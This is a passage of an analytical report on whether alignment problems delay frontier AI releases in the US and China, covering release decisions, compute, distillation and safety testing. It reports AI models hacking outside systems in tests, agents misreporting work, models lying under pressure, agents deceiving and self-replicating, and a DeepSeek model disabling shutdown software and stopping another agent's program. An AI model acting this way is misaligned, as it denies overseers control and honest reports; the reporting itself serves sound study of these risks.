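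Anthropic had similar problems that summer, when its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests that staff had set up wrongly. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It still released Sonnet 5.5 in late September, and Fable 5.2 topped Ahmed's late November standings. Pausing only some training environments can delay a later model without leaving a gap in the release calendar, so the effect on deployment is hard to measure.

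### Other reasons to wait

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a politically convenient moment. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also calling for the industry to slow down, and cancelling a launch made that call more credible.

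Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general was also asking a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. That was only a request, and no regulator is known to have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 is a better example of a government holding back a model, but it concerned who could use the model.

Alignment could still be the underlying cause if public pressure decided OpenAI's date. Aschenbrenner expected unsolved alignment to block deployment through such pressure, and agents that break into public websites provoke it. In that case, a better alignment method would still have helped, though perhaps not immediately, because officials and the public take longer to convince than a company's own testers.

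Ordinary commercial reasons may have mattered too. Even customers who care little about AI safety don't want an agent that misreports its work. Keeping the base model also made it fairly easy to skip a version and wait for the next. Developers pay 20% less to use GPT-6.2 Astra than GPT-6 Astra, so a shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation for the delay. OpenAI's own explanation, that the model had particular faults, is still the most convincing. The model involved in the 20 September escape was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company was not simply withdrawing a model that had embarrassed it.

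Chinese business journalists drew the same conclusion. 吕 (2026) argued in the Yicai article *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* that safety and alignment scores were becoming a real barrier to release. TMTPost's *OpenAI推迟模型发布，凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本* called controlling model behaviour a direct bottleneck in frontier development and pointed to a widening gap between the models companies can build and those they can safely release. Both articles were about American companies.

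### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to stop developing stronger models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, which now commits it to pausing only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The case for the change is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone. Its rivals continue, customers and researchers move to them, and the least careful company sets the pace. A company with a long lead can pause without these effects if it restarts before the others catch up. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race faces the same limit.

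The case against it is that the commitment may rarely apply, because it requires a significant lead. If that hypothetically meant six months, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have no duty to pause, however dangerous its new system was. Anthropic and OpenAI have been trading places at the top of the rankings, so neither may have such a lead for long. The danger also tends to be greatest when the race is close, which is when the commitment lapses.

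A rule like Anthropic's would require a pause only from a developer with a lead, so a trailing developer would never have to pause. If trailing developers did not pause in practice either, sharing alignment advances with them would bring few releases forward.

Stafford and colleagues' model suggests the opposite, since the laggard there can hold back before the leader does. But a real company gains sales and users from a release even when it comes second, so it has more reason to go ahead than the laggard in the model. A trailing company that cares about its reputation can still be more careful than its written policy requires. Anthropic did this in August, when it paused risky training environments without any obvious six-month lead. Its weaker commitment therefore gives rivals a better idea of what it will promise than of what it will do.

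### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2026 that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If so, safety checks at a company behind the frontier can delay a model. But he was suggesting at the time that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and an example of Meta being careful on its own helped his case.

"Safety and security" could also mean several things. Meta might have found that the model acted against instructions, that criminals could use it for hacking, or that its own systems were vulnerable to theft. Only the first is plainly a problem that alignment research would solve. In February 2025 Meta had published a framework under which it would stop developing a system that posed a critical risk, but the risks it listed were hacking and chemical and biological weapons, which mostly involve misuse.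 Since neither the fault nor the fix is known, the Muse delay is modest evidence that Meta was cautious and weaker evidence that alignment was the obstacle.

Meta has delayed a model for other reasons before. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had put off Llama 4 Behemoth, then its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve its capabilities enough to justify a release. A safety fix wouldn't have brought the release forward.

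xAI's record suggests a weaker gate. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months, but it took until August. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report. The launch came a day after the Grok account on X had posted praise of Hitler, and xAI kept to its date. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report, and xAI published one the following month.

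The final framework did contain a condition on honesty. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that pressures a model to state something it doesn't believe. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. Its successor, Grok 4.1, lied in 46% to 49%, depending on the mode, which was still under the limit, and xAI released it in November 2025. Ten months later, GPT-6.1 Astra also did worse on honesty than its predecessor.

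Lying under pressure in a written exercise is less alarming than misreporting real actions, and Grok 4.1 was a much weaker system. Still, a limit that lets a model lie up to half the time would stop very little. A foreign advance in honesty training wouldn't have brought Grok 4.1 out any earlier, though it would probably have made the model more honest.

Mistral gives little evidence either way. It sells access to some of its models and publishes the weights of others, and the choice doesn't seem to depend on how dangerous a model is. It withheld the weights of Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, but that December it published those of Mistral Large 3, a larger and newer model, under a licence that allows almost any use. If Mistral had feared misuse of open weights, it would more likely have done the reverse. Commercial reasons fit better, since customers who can download a model have less need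 to pay Mistral for access.

If Mistral sells access to Large 4 first and publishes the weights later, it could be protecting its sales, giving European customers time to test the model, or worrying about misuse. Only a named fault in the model's behavior would suggest that an alignment problem caused the delay.

### Do developers further behind have weaker gates?

OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped some of their work, and OpenAI has scrapped a launch. Meta has reported one delay but given little detail, xAI released a model that had become less honest, and Mistral's choices look commercial. These cases are only weak evidence that companies further behind are less willing to wait, because there are just five companies and only one has publicly withheld a nearly finished model over a specific alignment fault.

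The xAI case also fits poorly with a pattern based on distance from the frontier, because xAI was close to it when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. The company's culture may explain its behaviour better than its rank does. Meta and Mistral often publish their models' weights, which creates different risks for them to consider, and Mistral is subject to European law. Five companies are too few to separate these influences from the effect of being behind.

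Leaders also have more reason to fear alignment problems. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions partly because OpenAI had made it better at finishing hard tasks, and a weaker agent gives up before it reaches that point. Leaders tend to test their models more, and outside groups such as METR examine them more closely. A trailing developer may release without delay because it hasn't looked for the fault.

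Trailing developers may grow more cautious when their own models become as capable as the ones that worried OpenAI. A company seven months behind would have a model like GPT-6.1 Astra in about April 2027. It could then wait for a fix, withhold the model or release it with the fault, and its choice would be better evidence about its safety gate than anything it has done with weaker models.

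## How far do chips, talent and reliance on US models limit Chinese developers?

Whether a Chinese company has a model like GPT-6.1 Astra by April 2027 depends mainly on how much compute it can get and how much it can still learn from American models through distillation. Chip supply also determines how many customers the company can serve.

### What 16 times the compute is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much Chinese developers gain from American ones, as ChinaTalk reports in its article on an American slowdown. IFP estimates that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead in public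 releases is about seven months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts the expected lead by about 6.5 months, or half.

A sixteen-to-one advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds a little over three months. Errors in the chip count would then change the expected lead only slowly, but they could greatly change how much of China's catching up is left to explain by other factors. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, which would imply a lead of about ten months. Distillation and all other factors would then need to account for only three months of catching up. Both ratios could be right, because Parrack compares the two countries and IFP compares their leading companies.

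IFP calibrated its 6.5-month figure against the little evidence there is, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with its reasoning model R1, rather than deriving it by subtraction. Hindustan Times describes a result of this kind, in which a small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. But DeepSeek owned the stronger model and could see all of its reasoning. A company distilling Claude has to evade detection, usually can't see the full reasoning, and wants to improve a model that is already strong. IFP's two figures add up to roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes, which is reassuring, but stolen ideas or clever engineering worth six months would produce the same total.

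ChinaTalk's author suspects that the dependence is larger than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one way to benefit from following. The article calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. A company that waits can get much the same training for less and spend the savings elsewhere. Followers also learn which techniques work from blog posts, gossip and occasionally spies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

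One objection is that Chinese companies may have closed the gap by using their chips better. DeepSeek has produced efficiency techniques that developers elsewhere admire. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing because a company with more compute can run more experiments and should discover more such techniques, and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too. That is a good reason to doubt that efficiency explains most of the six months, but it could still explain some of it. Overall, the article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited by Hindustan Times, similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

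### What the crackdown on distillation shows

US security agencies are more certain than researchers that distillation matters to Chinese developers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy and said it significantly shortens their development. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Anthropic, five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign alone involved 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

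Distillation is especially valuable to a company short of chips. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller skips much of that trial and error by training on another model's finished answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that the American company's computers generate the data, and that once one Chinese developer has acquired a skill, others can distil it from that developer's model.

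There are serious doubts about how much distillation from US models matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a developer a very efficient start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looks at what three Chinese companies were earlier accused of using Claude for and finds the likely effect very mixed. It also points out that most distillation is fairly dull work in which a strong model cleans and refines data the developer already has, a task several models could do.

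Similar outputs don't prove distillation either. Researchers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the opening words of hidden reasoning that they had extracted from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its continuations were often strikingly similar to the originals. A DeepSeek model did not show the same resemblance to Claude. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

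A better test came when American companies began to block distillation more effectively. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters in November that the safeguards had slowed both companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This suggests that distillation was more than a minor convenience. Moonshot had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models as a substitute.

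Distillation seems to matter, though these reports can't show whether it is worth two months or seven. The blocks may not last. Resellers in China offer Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. An agent's actions are also harder to hide than its reasoning, because a coding agent has to edit files and run tests on the customer's machine, where the customer can record what it does. ChinaTalk therefore expects coding to remain open to distillation even if the reasoning stays hidden.

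### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

For years the United States has barred Chinese companies from importing the most advanced AI chips, but until recently they could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there began selling computing time to Chinese customers. Schneider, Patel and Nanos, in a November podcast, name Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as companies that could legally rent chips this way.

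Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide more than a set amount of compute from controlled chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100s, which were among the best chips in 2023. This is far too little compute to train a frontier model. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the ban on shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad.

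The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule tightens checks on foreign factories that make chips for designers without American approval. Data centres that already had Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain licences, so many existing rentals could continue until mid-February 2027. Suppliers reacted sooner, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

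Some chips reached China despite the import ban. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) claim in *No Red Flags*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that China received restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, or for fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more value in servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. This is because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so Taiwan's figures for exports to China leave out servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia.

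Nanos and his co-authors acknowledge that such mismatches are normal, and that the category includes ordinary servers that are legal to sell. But they note that servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive. This is good evidence that billions of dollars' worth of AI chips reached China, at least $11 billion in 2026 by their count. The 1.5-gigawatt figure rests mostly on the firm's own supply-chain data, which it sells and outsiders can't check. If IFP's count missed some of these chips, the American advantage is smaller than 16 to one.

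China also makes its own chips, mainly through Huawei, but Huawei's early supply came largely from abroad. In April 2025, Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had produced about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export rules. Together they gave China about as much compute as a million H100s. Heim put these chips about four years behind the best American ones. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected that, as enforcement tightened, Huawei would get only the TSMC wafers it could smuggle, and that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would not catch up quickly enough to matter by 2027.

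SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would also cut off China's access to more of the older machines. Memory is another limit, because AI chips need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. Heim wrote that Chinese companies had stockpiled enough in 2024 to last a few years. Such a stockpile would start to run low at about the time Huawei hopes to make many more chips.

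Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how these limits could affect Chinese developers. It compares all AI compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is. This comparison is broader than IFP's and gives a lower ratio.

| American policy | Compute ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China's own chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
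|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals allowed through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls on rentals, smuggling and licensed sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would double the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. At a little over three months per doubling, that would eventually add about three months to the American lead. Rhodium Group considers an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two most likely. By 2030, China's own chip output matters more than any US policy on rentals.

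Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argues that cutting off rentals to Chinese customers is a mistake, because it encourages smuggling and domestic production and gives up the power to cut them off later. Schneider replies that parts of the Chinese government are embarrassed by their companies' appetite for American chips and would welcome a push toward domestic ones. He says that even when the Trump administration offered chips, Beijing seemed unsure whether it wanted its companies to buy them. Some of China's chip shortage is therefore its government's choice.

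### Training a model and serving it

A Chinese developer short of chips can produce a strong model by putting most of them into a single training run, then struggle to run it for millions of customers. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but not many copies of it.

Serving users becomes harder as companies move from chatbots to agents, since an agent on a long task may call the model hundreds of times. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. Serving them competes with research for the same chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount of compute into its next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking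 the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

Chinese chips help more with running models for customers than with training them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly and without failures, whereas a developer can spread customers' requests over many smaller groups of chips. DIGITIMES's *China's next AI frontier is silicon, not smarter models* (2026) describes Chinese competition as moving from whose model performs best to whose can run at scale on chips made in China.

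A developer short of chips can avoid much of the problem by publishing its model's weights, because users then supply their own chips. This may be one reason that open weights suit Chinese companies, though most of them also want the publicity. Even a company with only enough chips to serve a few thousand customers could publish a dangerous model on the day it finished testing it.

### Talent, money, electricity and data

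More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours says more of them are staying there to work. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both came back from the United States, but they are exceptions among researchers who have left. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

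Chinese companies find it hard to attract researchers back from abroad because they pay roughly an eighth of what American companies offer and have fewer chips for experiments. DeepSeek has produced strong models even though it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so a shortage of people is probably a smaller obstacle than a shortage of chips. The two shortages are hard to separate, though, because more chips would also make Chinese companies better places to work.

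Money is tight for some companies. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, partly because it is hard to charge for models that anyone can download. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI out of their other businesses, while start-ups such as Moonshot depend more on investors. Moonshot was ready to spend $150 million on access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but The Information reported in November that it had scrapped the deal. The new rule would have made little difference to Moonshot's plans if money had been its only problem.

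China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some Americans expect it to win in AI for that reason. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and that power is of little use without chips. Cheap electricity does make the chip shortage somewhat less costly, because less efficient chips use more power for the same work.

The supposed Chinese advantage in data is weaker still. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and closed platforms such as WeChat keep their content from other companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that a lack of data drives independent Chinese companies to distil, and that the big technology companies have less need to. It noted that Anthropic hadn't accused them at the time. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, so having plenty of data doesn't seem to stop companies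 from distilling. The data that matters most now is the specialised material for post-training, and Chinese companies still buy some of it from abroad.

### What the companies say, and what came late

In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said that if China didn't close the gap between imitation and original work, it would "forever be a follower". The export rules have changed several times since then, but executives were making similar complaints in 2026.

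ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling any models but its own. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as giving another reason: distillation only copies what Claude can already do, so it might keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance pull ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which recounts both reports, also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said some companies distil Claude "Just to be fast" because they are short of chips and good training data.

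None of these people named alignment as a constraint. This is modest evidence that it isn't one, because they were talking about competition, and a founder has little reason to volunteer that he can't trust his own models.

The clearest late release in China is Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November 2026 date. One Reuters source partly blamed the safeguards against distillation, and said the new computing rule could push the launch from the end of the year into early 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of the original delay. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on a model about a quarter of the planned size.

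Moonshot has released a major model every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so its next flagship, Kimi K4, isn't due until about January 2027. A person familiar with the company estimated that K4 could slip to the middle of 2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas chips. Ahmed expects such pressures to leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. A company struggling with its model might prefer to blame Washington, but a failed safety test would also have been a respectable excuse, and these sources didn't give it.

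### How much room this leaves for alignment

IFP's figures suggest that a lack of compute alone would put China more than a year behind, and that learning from American models roughly halves the delay. The remaining delay is enough to explain the whole seven-month lag, even without alignment problems. Alignment could still add a delay at the end of development, because some safety work can't begin until the model exists. After Astra failed its tests, OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better version. If a Chinese developer were as careful as OpenAI, unsolved alignment might delay each release by a month or two, and a ready-made fix could save at most that much time.

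A developer limited by compute would gain even less from a shared, more efficient alignment method. The 5% to 6% of extra compute in the earlier example amounts to about a week, at a little over three months per doubling.

The limits differ by company and by kind of deployment. Moonshot and Z.ai are waiting for compute, so better alignment would do little to speed up their next flagship models. ByteDance and Alibaba have more chips and could sooner have a finished model that they don't trust. For a paid agent with millions of users, a shortage of chips to serve it will often be the last thing delaying launch. Alignment is more likely to delay internal use or the publication of weights, at developers that require a model to pass a safety check first.

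## Do Chinese developers release models with known safety failures?

Alignment problems delay a release only if the developer is willing to hold a model back because of them. One way to tell whether Chinese developers would do so is to check whether they have released models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

### What the companies publish

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis counted how often Chinese developers report safety tests. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), researchers recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available, then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. They excluded general claims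 of safety training and counted only numbers or substantive findings about a particular model, such as how often it resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

| What the company disclosed | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for a particular model | 13 | 1.5% |
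| Nothing about safety | 813 | 94.9% |

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* gives the first and last rows and reports that 31 models had a result at any time. The middle rows come from subtraction. The 13 models in the third row presumably had only vaguer statements.

These shares make the companies look worse than they are, because SemiAnalysis treated each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not extend a flagship's result to its variants. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and published it in ten sizes would score one in ten. The count also includes 116 research models, which few customers would use. But even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 product models, only 4.2% of those models would have one. SemiAnalysis also calculated a share for each company but warned against reading these as a safety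 ranking, because companies name and divide up their versions differently.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, who publish safety reports for some major launches, though xAI released Grok 4 without one. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results covering hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This finding is more telling because it doesn't depend on how variants are counted.

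The count measures disclosure, and the companies may test in private. DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. If it does, it has probably seen most of the faults that outsiders found within days using simple methods, and it released the models with them. A company that doesn't test released its models without checking for faults. Either way, the companies didn't wait for those faults to be fixed before releasing the models. The count would miss any model that failed a private test and was never released.

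### DeepSeek and the jailbreak problem

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, has the longest record of outside tests. Soon after its release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that their jailbreaks worked on every harmful prompt they tried. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI also tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

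NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's model were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow the attacker's instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware.

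The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the department had a reason to want this result. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so the test left out any filters DeepSeek puts around its own chatbot. It is still a fair test of what someone gets by downloading the model.

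DeepSeek's own figures support CAISI's. Its technical papers report that attackers could jailbreak its model up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek said that a separate risk-control system solved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project then took about five minutes to get dangerous instructions out of DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running. People who downloaded the weights didn't get the risk-control system. It is unclear whether DeepSeek had its figure before it launched R1, but the company did not withdraw the model once the weakness was public.

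DeepSeek improved the next versions. The most secure model in CAISI's test was R1-0528, an update from May 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, refused every harmful request that the safety group FAR.AI put to it directly. But Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that V4 Pro still had a weakness already publicised in an earlier DeepSeek model. This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer releasing a model with a known failure, because anyone at the company could have read about the weakness before launch.

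### Moonshot's four days

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a more mixed record. Z.ai released it with open weights on 16 June 2026 and reported no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered all three. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on real software with no openly criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

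These results came out three weeks after Z.ai had published the weights, too late for the company to act on them except in its next model. Moonshot had a better opportunity to act on test results for Kimi K3. It began selling access on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testing institutes reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking during their tests (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

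Moonshot still had four days in which it could have kept the model on its own servers. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that it published the weights within days of the assessment. Of the Chinese cases, this one comes closest to showing what a company does when two governments tell it about a safety failure before an irreversible release.

K3's release is weaker evidence about alignment, because K3's failure was one of misuse. Moonshot could have delayed for a month to teach K3 better refusals, but a determined hacker with the weights would have removed them in much less time. A delay would have made much difference only if Moonshot had withheld the weights until defenders had caught up, or permanently. A foreign advance in refusal training would therefore not have led Moonshot to release K3's weights sooner, and would have done little for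 safety after the release.

### Agents that resist being stopped

A model that misleads its user or evades control has an alignment problem in the stricter sense, and researchers in China have been documenting such behaviour for some time. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and found early signs of deception and self-replication. Its results closely resembled those of Western researchers. It also found that models trained to reason at length were more capable and therefore less safe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the study in his newsletter, Import AI.

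In autumn 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 200 research papers and technical documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* notes that researchers designed many of the experiments to provoke failures. In one, agents competing for a fictional customer contract made false claims in 88% of sessions with models from Alibaba and Moonshot and in 84% with one from DeepSeek, according to the AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*. Those shares rose by 12 to 20 percentage points when the agents could learn from earlier rounds. American models behaved similarly.

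The most detailed test of a recent Chinese model comes from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through DeepSeek's public service between 4 and 25 October 2026, before and after the model's release on 17 October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it was warned of imminent shutdown. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

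So the model usually obeys a clear instruction, but without one it often puts finishing the job first. A business could reduce the problem by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, which may partly explain why a company would feel able to release such a model, but the problem would still occur one time in 50. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

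V4.1 Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models on several tests, including the one that explicitly instructed it to allow shutdown, so DeepSeek had already released models that were worse in this respect. DeepSeek isn't known to have withdrawn any of those earlier models, and it did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek had seen the 39% figure before the release, because Fangcun had no private access to the model. V4.1 Flash-1017 was still the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after it came out.

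OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three weeks earlier over similar faults. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, discourages comparisons that single out DeepSeek. He told the state-run *Global Times*, in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that the test was meant to show problems common to large AI models. The article also says that DeepSeek's performance approached or matched that of leading closed models in several areas. GPT-6.1 Astra was also far more capable, so the same faults could do more harm. A tendency to override restrictions didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing its model, but the two decisions don't show that OpenAI is the more careful company.

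### How long do finished models wait?

ChinaTalk claims that Chinese companies rush models out while American ones hold theirs for months. At least one well-documented American case supports this. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety and alignment work. But OpenAI had little competition then, and the GPT-6.1 Astra episode shows that it now plans releases much closer together.

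Chinese developers rarely say when they finish training a model, so outsiders can mostly measure only the last stage before release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began selling access to the model. *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced a small test of V4.1 Flash on 8 September, limited to 20 simultaneous requests per account. The version that Fangcun tested came out 39 days later. DeepSeek called the September model an intermediate version, so it was probably still improving the model during that time, and the finished version may have waited only a few days before release.

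SemiAnalysis's count gives the claim some indirect support. Among the 31 models with a result, more than twice as many got one after launch as before it. If companies spent months testing finished models, more of them would presumably have results to publish on launch day. But some of the later results may have appeared in technical papers that took time to write, and the tests might have been run before launch.

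A basic safety check needn't take long. CAISI tested R1 within a week, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out seven days after Moonshot began selling access to it. A company has better access to its own model and could do the same before launch. If Chinese companies are skipping this step to save a week, an alignment advance won't speed up their releases, because they aren't spending time on the problem it would solve.

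A trailing company also has commercial reasons to hurry. If it finishes a model that is seven months behind and holds it for two months, the model will be nine months behind at release, and another Chinese company may have published something better by then. A leading American company that waits two months may still have the best model when it launches. So Chinese companies could wait less than American ones even if executives in both countries worried equally about safety.

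The claim is plausible, and the few dates that outsiders know fit it. But those dates come from only two companies, and they can't support an estimate as exact as ChinaTalk's extra two months.

### Before the public sees a model

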